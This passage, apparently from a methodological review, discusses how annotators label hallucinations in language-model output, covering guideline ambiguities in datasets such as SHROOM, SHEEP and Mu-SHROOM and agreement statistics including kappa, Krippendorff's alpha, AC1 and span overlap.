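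Another SHROOM item depended on the meaning of "cigarette", which the instructions did not specify. Some people use the word for anything rolled up and smoked, while others assume that a cigarette contains tobacco. Mickus and colleagues consider the question open and give it as an example of why annotators' votes were split on about 30% of the items. Telling annotators which meaning to use would probably have produced more uniform answers, but Mickus and colleagues would have needed to foresee the problem, and a list of such rulings could grow very long.

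To check quality, the researchers reviewed 200 answers from ten annotators and judged all of them sound, meaning they could reconstruct a reason for each. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it cannot show that everyone followed the same rule, because two opposite answers about the cigarette would both pass.

Annotators who check text against an image also need to know whether they may use background knowledge. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues built SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 texts in four languages about images, some written by language models and some by people who made mistakes on purpose. Three annotators marked the errors in each text, and a hallucination was anything that the image contradicted or did not support. The researchers had trouble deciding whether annotators should rely on the image alone or also use what they knew, and some conclusions were obvious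 only to people with the right background. They settled on the rule that a factual claim is a hallucination if nobody can verify it from the image.

Under this rule, a caption that places an ordinary beach in Thailand clearly contains a hallucination. Many countries have sand and palm trees, so the picture cannot confirm the location, even if the photographer was in Thailand. The rule is less clear for a caption that names Paris when the Eiffel Tower is visible. Anyone who recognises the tower can verify the city, but the knowledge that it stands in Paris comes from the annotator, not the picture. "Paris" is therefore a hallucination if the rule is applied strictly, but acceptable if the rule allows common knowledge.

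The generous reading is closer to how people look at photographs, but it makes the label depend on who the annotator is. Nearly everyone recognises the Eiffel Tower, but if the picture showed the television tower in Tallinn, an Estonian annotator might accept "Tallinn" and an Italian might mark it. Guidelines could avoid this by letting annotators look landmarks up, though this would slow the work.

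**Hedged statements.** In SHEEP, annotators were not to mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", because Mickus and colleagues want models to express doubt. The rule in *Halluscoring 2026* is similar: a hedged mistake is an error but not a hallucination. If a model writes "It looks like a bus" about a picture of a van, the SHEEP rule could mean that annotators leave only "it looks like" unmarked and still mark "a bus", or that the hedge protects the whole statement. An example in the guidelines would settle which reading applies.

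**Too much detail.** Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 successor to SHROOM, asked annotators to mark errors in answers to questions in 14 languages. Liu and Chen (2025), who entered the contest, quote the annotators' definition of hallucination in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*. It first describes a hallucination as content that the reference does not support, then restates this as an answer that is "more specific than it should be", given the information in the context.

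Liu and Chen object that the two halves do not match. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to tell the truth (the maxim of quality) and to give as much information as necessary but no more (the maxim of quantity). A hallucination breaks the first expectation, while an answer that is too specific breaks the second. Liu and Chen add that the right amount of detail is a matter of opinion. In one of their examples, an answer says an Olympic Games was held in "Beijing, China". An annotator could call this redundant because the answer has already identified the Games, but that does not affect whether the place is right.

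The organisers may well have meant "more specific than it should be" as "more specific than the reference justifies". Read that way, the phrase describes van Deemter's category of texts that are too strong, and the two halves of the definition fit together much better. But annotators had to work from the wording, and "should" could lead them to think about good style. The first half of the definition would have been clearer on its own.

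**Typos and gibberish.** Liu and Chen used language models as annotators and found that the models often marked typos and grammatical mistakes, which the human annotators rarely marked. When they explicitly told one small model to ignore such mistakes, the overlap between its marks and the human ones in English fell from about 40% to 29%. They suspect that the model could not tell typos from hallucinations. People may well follow such an instruction better, but the result is a good reason to test a new rule before adopting it.

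They also found a Chinese answer about a film director that had collapsed into a list of titles with stray percentages. In cases like this, annotators marked percent signs and brackets as hallucinations in some places and not in others. When a text doesn't make sense, it is hard to tell what it claims, let alone which part is wrong. The scoring rule that gives gibberish a 1 handles such texts, though crudely. Another solution is to remove them before annotation, as the SHROOM organisers tried to do by selecting fluent outputs.

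Asking annotators to label the type of error creates more borderline cases. SHEEP has five types: invention, mischaracterisation, misread text, miscounting and other. Mickus and colleagues kept the list short to avoid confusing annotators. They also had a language model sort some of the texts in advance, using instructions close to those given to annotators. The model's instructions give "red bus" as an invention if the picture contains no bus, and calling a van a "bus" as a mischaracterisation. Both examples apply if the text mentions a red bus and the picture shows a red van but no bus. Invention and mischaracterisation were among the types that people and the model confused.

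The model's instructions also defined hallucination more narrowly than the human guidelines did. They covered only information that contradicts the image, while human annotators also had to mark information that the image does not support. For example, if a text gives the name of a dog in a photograph, a human annotator should mark the name, but the model could reasonably leave it unmarked. The model's instructions were also inconsistent with each other, because the description of "invention" mentions unsupported actions, which the definition of hallucination leaves out.

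No set of guidelines will cover every case. The SHEEP annotators practised on ten items that did not count, attended a briefing and could consult a shared list of questions and answers while they worked. Such a list lets organisers make rulings as problems come up, but texts labelled before a ruling may follow a different rule from those labelled after it. The SHEEP annotators could change earlier answers, but this helps only if annotators remember which answers to change.

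### When inference is part of the job

The measured hallucination rate can change several-fold depending on how much inference annotators allow. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) examines medical notes that a language model wrote from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. Such a note records the patient's complaints, examination findings, an assessment and a plan, and it has to contain some inference to be useful. In one conversation, a patient describes a burning pain in his upper stomach after meals and says he has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The note lists a peptic ulcer, which the doctor never names as a diagnosis.

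The researchers had a language model judge the claims in the notes under two sets of instructions. The strict instructions were to mark any claim nobody had directly stated in the conversation. Under these, the model flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because he had used the brand name, Zestril. It also flagged the ulcer. The more generous instructions allowed paraphrases, equivalent drug names and any inference a trained clinician would draw.

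| Who judged the notes | Mean hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Model with strict instructions | 35.2% |
| Model with generous instructions | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the strict rate mostly measures the design of the evaluation. They are probably right about the paraphrases, since no doctor would call "emesis" a fabrication. The size of the effect is less certain because more than the definition changed. With the generous instructions, the model also received entries from a medical knowledge base, checked each claim against all parts of the conversation and treated "hallucinated" as a last resort. The paper does not report how many people labelled the notes or what guidelines they followed. If they were told to accept medical inference, that would explain why their rate was close to that of a model with the same instruction. Similar averages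 also do not show that people and the model flagged the same claims.

The study comes from a company, Augnito, and any company that sells software for writing medical notes would benefit from a definition that gives lower error rates. This is a reason to look closely at what the generous rule allows, though it does not make the argument wrong.

The paper's example contains some doubtful cases. The note gives the patient a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, where one pack-year means a pack a day for a year. The patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, so the figure is correct only if he averaged a pack a day. Vachhani and colleagues accept the phrase "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but nobody in the conversation measures or mentions any. They also accept a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist,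 because medical guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never suggested it.

The ulcer diagnosis is an interpretation, so another doctor who reads the note can compare it with the symptoms and disagree. But that doctor would assume that somebody had asked about the patient's smoking history and observed the patient's condition. Guidelines for medical notes could therefore allow inference in the assessment but require every recorded finding to come from the conversation.

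## How agreement between annotators is calculated

Even with good guidelines, annotators sometimes give different answers, and most projects publish a measure of how well they agree. The result depends a good deal on the statistic used. For the same labels, one common coefficient can be 0.37 and another 0.88, both calculated correctly.

### Percentage agreement and the correction for chance

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, which is the number of items to which two annotators gave the same label divided by the number that both labelled. It is easy to understand and works with any set of categories, but Artstein and Poesio explain why it is a poor way to compare studies. Two people who label at random will agree half the time if there are two categories and only a third of the time if there are three. Chance agreement is also higher when one category is much more common than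 the others.

Most other coefficients therefore subtract the agreement that annotators would reach by chance. If *P* is the observed agreement and *E* the agreement expected by chance, the coefficient is

(*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

The top of the fraction is how far the annotators got beyond chance, and the bottom is how far they could have got. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse. The coefficients differ in how they calculate *E*. For a yes/no label, where "yes" means that an annotator flags an answer as a hallucination, the main versions are:

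- Cohen's kappa applies to two annotators who label the same items. Each has a personal rate of flagging. If Anna flags a share *a* of the answers and Ben a share *b*, then *E* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).
- Fleiss's kappa applies to two or more annotators, as long as every item gets the same number of labels. It uses one pooled rate. If *p* is the share of all labels that are flags, then *E* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².
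- The free-marginal version ignores the actual rates and assumes that all categories are equally likely. For a yes/no label *E* is always 0.5, so the coefficient is simply 2*P* − 1. Researchers also call it PABAK, Bennett's S or the Brennan–Prediger coefficient.

Cohen's and Fleiss's versions usually give similar results. If Anna and Ben each flag 50 of 1,000 answers, the two values are identical. If Anna flags 80 and Ben flags 20, all of them among Anna's 80, Cohen's kappa is 0.38 and Fleiss's is 0.37. Artstein and Poesio recommend a pooled rate for measuring reliability, because the aim is to find out whether other people could repeat the work, and the habits of these particular annotators might make it harder to repeat.

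Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if annotators had drawn their labels at random from the pool of all labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short formula for two annotators, a yes/no label and no missing answers:

α = 1 − (*n* − 1) *d* / (*n*₀ *n*₁)

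Here *n* is the total number of labels, *d* is the number of items on which the annotators disagree, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels. In Krippendorff's example, Meg and Owen judge ten items and disagree on four. They use "no" 14 times and "yes" 6 times, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6), or about 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

For simple categories, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss's kappa, apart from a small correction for sample size. Unlike Fleiss's kappa, it also works when some annotators skip items. Researchers can also weight disagreements, so that ratings of 1 and 5 count as further apart than ratings of 4 and 5.

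### The same 94% with rare and common errors

Suppose Anna and Ben each flag 50 of 1,000 answers and have 20 flags in common.

| | Ben flags | Ben passes |
|---|---|---|
| Anna flags | 20 | 30 |
| Anna passes | 30 | 920 |

The two annotators both flag 20 of the 1,000 answers and both pass 920, so they agree on 940, or 94%. Each flags 5% of the answers. By chance, both would flag an answer 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5%. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

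Now suppose errors are common and each annotator flags 500 answers, 470 of them the same. They disagree on 60 answers, so agreement is again 94%. But chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88.

The table below also includes a third case, in which both annotators flag 5% of answers at random. The last row shows Gwet's AC1, a coefficient many researchers use for skewed labels. Its chance term is *E* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks as one label becomes rarer.

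| | Flags rare (5%) | Flags common (50%) | Random flags (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 94% | 94% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa, alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Free-marginal | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Kappa is low in the first column because the annotators often disagree about which answers to flag. Ben flagged only 20 of the 50 answers that Anna flagged (40%). When errors are common, he flagged 470 of her 500 (94%). Artstein and Poesio show that when a label is rare, kappa is approximately the share of one annotator's flags that the other also flagged. The 920 answers that both annotators passed add little to kappa, because two people who rarely flag anything will pass most of the same answers whatever the answers contain.

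### The dispute over kappa

Statisticians have argued about this result for decades, often calling it the "kappa paradox". *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes a growing number of complaints since 2013 about the "paradoxes and abnormalities" of Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. The main objection is that kappa depends on how common the label is, so a low value may be weak evidence about the annotators' reliability.

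*High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for evaluators with fixed rates of correct judgements and finds that it falls as one category becomes much more common than the other. For example, suppose two annotators each catch 95% of errors, wrongly flag 5% of correct answers, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of answers however common errors are, but kappa will be 0.81 if half the answers contain errors and about 0.45 if only 5% do.

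Artstein and Poesio accept the arithmetic but consider the low value justified. Reliability means that annotators can tell the categories apart, and when one category is rare, this depends on whether they agree on the rare one. In the example of the two skilled annotators, when 5% of answers contain errors, about half of each annotator's flags are false alarms because there are so many correct answers to flag by mistake. Each flag is therefore less trustworthy than it would be in a balanced sample.

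Cohen's kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most items, which people find frustrating. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 of them (88%), but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the two ratings were about equally common, with agreement still at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. In the original data, however, both examiners chose "no" for only one eye, while seven other eyes got a "no" from just one of them. Someone who needed to know which eyes were unsuitable would have good reason to worry about these ratings.

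Kappa can also be exactly zero when annotators rarely disagree. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of public comments about harm from AI, two annotators checked the output of an automatic system and judged most of it correct. Kappa was 0.000 on samples where one annotator gave every item the same label. For example, if Carla passes all 1,000 answers and Anna flags 50, observed and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is zero. The researchers concluded from AC1 and percentage agreement that reliability was strong. The annotators did mostly agree, but an annotator who gives every item the same label provides no evidence that they can tell the two labels apart.

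The alternatives to kappa have the opposite weakness. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, note that AC1 and the free-marginal coefficient can be positive even when two annotators choose labels at random, as long as both annotators favour the same label. In the table, annotators who didn't read the answers score 0.81 and 0.90.

The free-marginal coefficient is still useful for comparing samples with different error rates, which is why Mickus and colleagues used a version of it for SHEEP. But for a yes/no label, it is only percentage agreement rescaled. Kappa is probably more informative when hallucinations are rare and the flags matter most, though readers should not compare kappas from datasets with very different hallucination rates. When labels are fairly balanced, the two coefficients have similar values. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), for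 example, annotators labelled about 61% of a sample of news articles as relevant, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.74, compared with 0.75 for the free-marginal version.

Menzner and Leidner recommend that researchers choose their main coefficient before seeing the results. They should also publish the percentage agreement, how often annotators used each label, and at least one other coefficient. For two annotators and a yes/no label, publishing the four counts in the table above would be even better, since readers could then calculate any of these coefficients themselves.

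### From pairwise agreement to split votes

Three annotators can partly agree, so researchers usually count the pairs of annotators who agree. Anna, Ben and Carla form three pairs. If Anna and Ben flag an answer and Carla does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so the answer scores 1/3. If all three give the same label, it scores 1. These are the only possible scores with a yes/no label.

Let *u* be the share of items on which all three annotators agree. The mean pairwise agreement *P* is then

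*P* = *u* × 1 + (1 − *u*) × 1/3 = (1 + 2*u*) / 3

Solving for the share of split votes gives

1 − *u* = 3(1 − *P*) / 2

The share of items with a split vote is thus one and a half times the pairwise disagreement.

| Mean pairwise agreement | Unanimous items | Split votes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| 94% | 91% | 9% |
| 90% | 85% | 15% |
| 80% | 70% | 30% |
| 70% | 55% | 45% |
| 33.3% | 0% | 100% |

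When three annotators answer a yes/no question, at least two must give the same answer. At least one of the three pairs therefore agrees, so pairwise agreement cannot fall below one third. This makes a figure of 70% weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if the minimum were zero.

If a paper gives only the free-marginal coefficient *F*, the share of items with split votes is 3(1 − *F*)/4. If it gives Fleiss's kappa (κ), the reader also needs *p*, the share of labels that are flags, and the formula is 3*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − κ). With a kappa of 0.8, annotators split on 15% of items if half the labels are flags, but on only about 3% if 5% of the labels are flags.

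These conversions require exactly three labels per item and two categories. With three categories, the annotators could each choose a different one, and the item would score 0. The published percentage must also be a mean over pairs of annotators, and it is not always calculated that way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines raw agreement as the share of items on which all annotators agree. Under that definition, 94% agreement means that the vote was split on 6% of items, not 9%.

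A project with three annotators does not always have three labels per item. For the Polish index, the researchers measured agreement on 40 articles for each pair of annotators, or 120 in total. These numbers suggest that only two annotators read each article, in which case no article could have a two-to-one split.

An average can also hide which annotator disagrees with the others. Suppose Anna and Ben always agree and Carla differs from them on 9% of answers. The pairwise figures are 100%, 91% and 91%, which average 94%. The average would be the same if the three annotators took equal turns being the one who differed on that 9%. In the Polish data, two pairs of annotators agreed on 92.5% and 95% of articles, but the third pair agreed on only 75%. All three figures are worth publishing because organisers can fix the problem if one annotator reads the guidelines differently.

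### Ratings on a scale

Some projects ask for a number instead of a category, such as how serious an error is from 1 to 5. Percentage agreement would count 4 against 5 as a complete disagreement, so researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. If *B* is the variance between items and *W* is the variance among ratings of the same item, then for a single rater

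ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

If a dataset uses the mean of *k* ratings, the raters' individual errors partly cancel out, and the formula is

ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*/*k*)

A reliability of 0.50 for a single rater corresponds to 0.75 for the mean of three raters, so a paper should state which value it reports. The single-rater value applies if one person will rate each remaining item, and the value for the mean applies if the dataset contains the average of three ratings for each item.

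These formulas are for the simplest design, in which different people may rate each item. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, lists other versions for projects in which the same people rate every item. Some of these measure absolute agreement, while others measure only consistency. If Anna rates three errors 2, 3 and 4 and Ben rates them 3, 4 and 5, Ben's rating is always one point higher. The consistency version therefore gives 1, while the absolute agreement version gives 0.67. Consistency is enough for ranking errors by severity, but not for counting how many score 4 or more.

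Fleiss, Nee and Landis (1979) showed in *Large sample variance of kappa* that when different sets of raters judge different items, kappa and the single-rater version are identical except for terms that vanish as the number of items grows. A published kappa is therefore best read as the reliability of one annotator's labels, even if three people labelled every answer.

### Overlap between marked spans

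Kappa is also harder to calculate when annotators mark spans. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, explain that the usual kappa requires a count of negative findings, but people who mark things freely record only the positive ones. The number of spans an annotator decided not to mark is therefore unknown.

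If researchers treat each word as an item, two annotators who found the same error can have lower agreement than one who found it and one who missed it. In the 21-word answer about cells, Anna marked "RNA", Ben marked "the double helix of your RNA", and Carla missed the error and marked nothing. Anna and Ben agree on 16 of the 21 words (76%), while Anna and Carla agree on 20 (95%).

The usual solution is intersection over union (IoU), which leaves out everything that neither annotator marked:

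IoU = characters that both marked / characters that at least one marked

Anna's span has 3 characters and Ben's has 28, including spaces, so their IoU is 3/28, or about 0.11. Each has an IoU of 0 with Carla's. IoU ranks the pairs correctly, but 0.11 looks like near-total disagreement even though Anna and Ben found the same mistake. The score is low because Ben marked the whole noun phrase, and the same would happen with any short error that one annotator marked tightly and another marked generously.

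The same thing happens with longer spans. In an example from SHEEP, a model was asked what a black sheep was doing and answered in French that it was grazing, with its head bent towards the grass. All three annotators agreed that the answer contained an error and labelled it as an invention, but one marked four separate phrases, another marked two long stretches and the third marked the entire answer. The IoUs for the three pairs of annotators are 0.58, 0.54 and 0.66.

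Other span scores treat boundaries differently. The F1 score for two annotators is twice the overlap divided by the combined length of their spans, which gives Anna and Ben 6/31, or about 0.19. James describes a common version that counts only exact matches, which gives them 0. Artstein and Poesio describe a version of Krippendorff's alpha for spans in which disagreement is the square of the length that does not overlap. Ben's 25 extra characters would count as 625, while Carla's failure to mark "RNA" would count as 9.

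No single score distinguishes an error that one annotator missed from one that an annotator marked too widely. Researchers can therefore report both how often annotators agree on whether an answer contains an error and how much their marked spans overlap when both marked something. They also need to state how they score texts that neither annotator marked, because intersection over union (IoU) is then 0/0. If a project counts these cases as 1, its average will be high when most texts are unmarked.

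### What counts as good agreement

Many papers describe a coefficient in words. The most common scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these limits were arbitrary.

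Computational linguists have tended to use a stricter rule from Krippendorff, in which values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff presented the lower limit very cautiously and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". In a textbook, Neuendorf found that only values of 0.90 or more would be acceptable to everyone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, however, gives 0.6 as generally acceptable. Depending on the standard used, a kappa of 0.7 can therefore be considered "substantial", enough for tentative conclusions, or inadequate.

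Terms such as "fair" also don't show which coefficient was used. Anna and Ben's agreement on the 1,000 answers with rare errors is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by free-marginal kappa. Small samples add further uncertainty. In the Polish study, the pair of annotators who agreed least had a kappa of 0.47, but with only 40 articles, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial". According to James, span scores such as IoU have no standard scale.

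A more useful standard depends on what the labels are for. A 9% rate of split votes could easily matter when comparing two detectors whose hallucination rates differ by two percentage points. The same labels might be good enough to show that one model hallucinates five times as often as another.

These formulas compare the annotators' labels only with each other, so even perfect agreement would not show that the labels are correct. If every annotator swapped "yes" and "no" throughout, all the yes/no coefficients would stay the same.

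The number of disagreements sets a minimum for the number of mistakes. If each answer has one correct label, every time Anna and Ben disagree, one of them is wrong. With 60 disagreements, at least 60 of their 2,000 labels (3%) are mistakes.

Worse annotation can even raise agreement scores. Suppose the 30 answers only Anna flagged do contain errors. If she had missed them, as Ben did, agreement would have been 97% instead of 94% and kappa 0.56 instead of 0.37, but the dataset would have lost 30 correct flags.

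## How far annotators agree on answers, spans and error types

When several people separately judge whether a model's answer contains a hallucination, their agreement in published studies ranges from fairly poor (a kappa of 0.39, for summaries of news articles) to almost perfect (0.98, for factual questions with an answer key). People usually agree less when they also have to mark the wrong words or name the type of error. Most studies differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one got a higher figure than another, but a few changed one condition and kept most of the others fixed.

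### Whole answers

Annotators agree most when they have the correct answers. In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators with verified answers to all 827 Arabic questions labelled 14,059 responses from 17 models. Their Cohen's kappa for each model ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. At a kappa of 0.94, they disagreed on at most about 3% of responses.

The contest also used HalluTruthQA, a set of 4,000 questions about Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Annotators agreed on whether an answer was hallucinated with a kappa of 0.92. One question asks for the name of the tenth day of the month of Dhu al-Hijja. The reference answer is "the Day of Sacrifice", and the model answered "the Day of Arafa". An annotator can see that the two answers differ without knowing the Islamic calendar.

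Some cases need judgement even when annotators have the verified answer. Another question in the contest was in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. The verified answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. A model answered "1945". The date matched, but the annotators labelled the answer "hallucinated", presumably because the model had accepted the false premise.

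Annotators can disagree even when they have a reference to check against. The SHROOM annotators also saw one beside every output, but Mickus and colleagues found that their votes were split on 29 to 32% of the items, depending on the part of the dataset. Five people judged each of the 4,000 outputs. They came from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks, and needed only to be fluent in English and not to have taken part in the pilot study.

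The difference between the two contests is probably due largely to the kind of comparison annotators made. In SHROOM, the output and the reference were often two phrasings of roughly the same idea, and annotators had to decide whether one supported the other. Support can be a matter of degree, while two dates are either the same or different. The SHROOM organisers also wanted outputs of graded quality, which would add borderline cases. Annotators rarely agreed that a paraphrase was a hallucination, but clear cases were more common among translations and definitions.

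Mickus and colleagues caution that five annotators are few, and that a larger group might produce clearer majorities. The split votes still limit what the contest can show about detectors. A program that got every clear item right and guessed at random on the other 30% would score about 85%, which is roughly how well the best entries did.

Open-ended text leaves more room for interpretation. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) had a model write balanced answers to questions such as whether abortion should be legal. The model received a list of arguments for each side and was supposed to use all of them and no others. Ten annotators checked 274 answers, with five annotators per answer. They looked for hallucinations (arguments not on the list) and coverage errors (listed arguments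 that the answer left out).

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for hallucinations and 0.73 for coverage errors. One likely reason is that annotators can check for omissions systematically, by looking in the answer for each of the two to six listed arguments. To find an addition, they have to decide whether a sentence makes a new argument or rephrases an old one. Chang and colleagues mention answers in which "consensus" became "unanimity", and careful people could easily disagree about whether that is a new claim. Alpha also depends on how common each error was, so the gap may have more than one cause. The majority vote matched the researchers' own labels on 90% of answers for hallucinations and 94% for coverage errors.

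In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had three annotators label each response from one model on three tasks. Agreement on whether a response contained a hallucination (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.39 for summaries of news articles, 0.50 for replies in a conversation and 0.55 for descriptions of restaurants. This order makes sense because annotators had to search a whole article to check a summary, but only a single sentence of facts to check a reply and a short list of attributes to check a restaurant description.

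The three tasks differ much less in how often one annotator disagreed with the other two than they do in kappa. In the final dataset, 28% of the summaries, 70% of the replies and 54% of the descriptions contained a hallucination. If the annotators flagged responses at about these rates (*p*), the formula 3*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − κ) gives split votes on about 37% of summaries, 32% of replies and 34% of descriptions. The summaries have a much lower kappa partly because hallucinations were rarer in them.

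Annotators are more likely to disagree on a yes/no label for a long answer than for a short one, because each claim is another chance for one of them to make a mistake. Suppose two annotators each wrongly flag 5% of correct claims, independently and at random. If an answer makes one correct claim, they will disagree about it 9.5% of the time. If it makes ten, each annotator will flag at least one claim in 40% of such answers, and they will disagree on the label for 48%. Real annotators tend to wrongly flag the same claims, so the effect is smaller in practice.

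### Where an error begins and ends

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement on both whole responses and spans. The corpus has 17,790 responses that six models wrote from supplied documents or data. Two annotators labelled each response separately, and a third person reviewed it if their labels differed considerably. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field.

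The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses, but only 78.8% at the span level. Since 43% of the responses contained a hallucination, the response-level agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83. The span-level figure is harder to interpret because it depends on whether two marks have to match exactly or only overlap.

The layout of the task may have helped. Annotators saw all six responses to a source on one page, so they would have known the source well by the last response. A strange claim in one response would also have stood out beside the other five.

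Annotators can find the same mistake and still mark different words. In one example from the corpus, a source recommended 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and added that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model advised an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The published annotation covers all eleven of these words. An annotator could instead mark only the two numbers, since changing them to 24 and 30 would correct the sentence, or only "the best", since "good pictures" would also be correct. These last two marks share no words, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0, even though both annotators would have understood the error.

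CH-Wang and colleagues tried to prevent such differences by asking annotators to mark the smallest span that would have to change, but the annotators still disagreed about boundaries. When a model called a restaurant "high rated", one annotator marked both words and another marked only "high", which gives an IoU of 0.4. CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators generally agreed on what the model had made up but varied in where they began and ended the mark. This rule cannot fully prevent such disagreement, because people may have different corrections in mind.

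In Mu-SHROOM, the dataset of answers in 14 languages, Liu and colleagues found a Chinese answer in which the gold label covers only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer" and leaves out the last, which means "person". The man described was a producer, so the label should not have covered any of the word.

Liu and colleagues suspected that people who highlight errors skim the text, and that they would read more carefully if they had to correct it. They asked 40 people to rewrite 15 Chinese answers each from Mu-SHROOM, changing as little as possible to make everything true. Four people rewrote each of the 150 answers. Two of them could check facts with Google and two with GPT-4o. A word processor recorded every deletion, and the researchers counted deleted text as hallucinated.

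The measure of agreement was the share of pairs of annotators who treated a token in the same way. It averaged 0.76 for rewriting and 0.46 for the original highlights. (Another passage in the paper gives about 0.80 for rewriting.) The rewriters also found more to change, especially under strict rules about how many people had to agree:

| Share of annotators required | Hallucinated tokens per answer, highlighting | Hallucinated tokens per answer, rewriting |
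|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Rewriting may well make people more careful, but the comparison was uneven because the original annotators could consult only Wikipedia and up to six of them had highlighted each answer. Six people are less likely to be unanimous than four. If each annotator independently marks a wrong token 90% of the time, all four will mark it in 66% of cases and all six in 53%.

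The score of 0.46 is also suspiciously low. With five or six annotators, the lowest possible score for a token is 0.4, when they split evenly or nearly evenly. For the average to be 0.46, annotators could have been unanimous about at most a tenth of the tokens, including those that nobody marked. The annotators may really have disagreed that much, or the Mu-SHROOM calculation may have left out unmarked tokens, which would lower the score.

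People who rewrite an answer also delete text that isn't false. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant changed the film to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the prize, but the sentence no longer fitted an answer about another film. Some annotators would mark that sentence as part of the hallucination, while others would mark only the title.

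The choice between Google and GPT-4o did not significantly affect how much people deleted. Agreement also did not differ significantly between open-ended questions, such as one about the history of a country, and questions that ask for a list or a number, although Liu and colleagues had expected less agreement on the open-ended ones. Participants still disagreed about some edits under the new method. In one answer, the Chinese spelling of a director's name differed slightly from the spelling in the question, and some participants corrected it while others left it alone.

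### The same annotators on three kinds of text

SHEEP, the dataset of texts about images, gives the clearest evidence that agreement depends on where the errors come from, because the same people followed the same guidelines for all three kinds of text. In most comparisons between studies, the annotators and guidelines differ as well as the texts.

Mickus and colleagues collected 5,000 texts in each of Chinese, English, French and Italian. The texts were answers to questions from two existing datasets, one designed to provoke hallucinations and one with pictures of unusual objects, such as three-legged cats. Each language had its own group of 11 or 12 annotators, mostly students at European universities, who each labelled about 1,250 texts over a month.

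The 5,000 texts in each language consisted of:

- 2,300 answers drawn at random from the output of five models.
- 2,300 answers from the same models that one of the five, Gemma 3, had preselected to get a better balance of error types.
- 400 answers that people had written with a deliberate mistake. Writers produced 100 in each language, and the team translated them into the other three by machine and corrected the translations.

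Agreement rose from the random answers to the preselected ones and again to the human-written ones.

| | Random | Preselected | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain an error? (free-marginal alpha) | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Split votes on that question | 44% | 41% | 32% |
| Type of error, all texts (alpha) | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Type of error, if all three annotators found one (alpha) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

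The split votes follow from the formula 3(1 − *F*)/4. The values for error types come from an appendix. One of its tables seems to have two column headings swapped, but the other tables make the order clear.

On 44% of the random answers, one annotator disagreed with the other two about whether the text contained any error. Random answers are the most realistic of the three types, since nobody selected them for errors.

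The human-written errors were probably easier to agree on because of the writers' instructions. Each answer was to contain only one type of mistake, which an annotator had to be able to find from the picture without a web search. Models don't follow such rules, and may add a claim that the picture neither confirms nor refutes, or make several related mistakes in a row.

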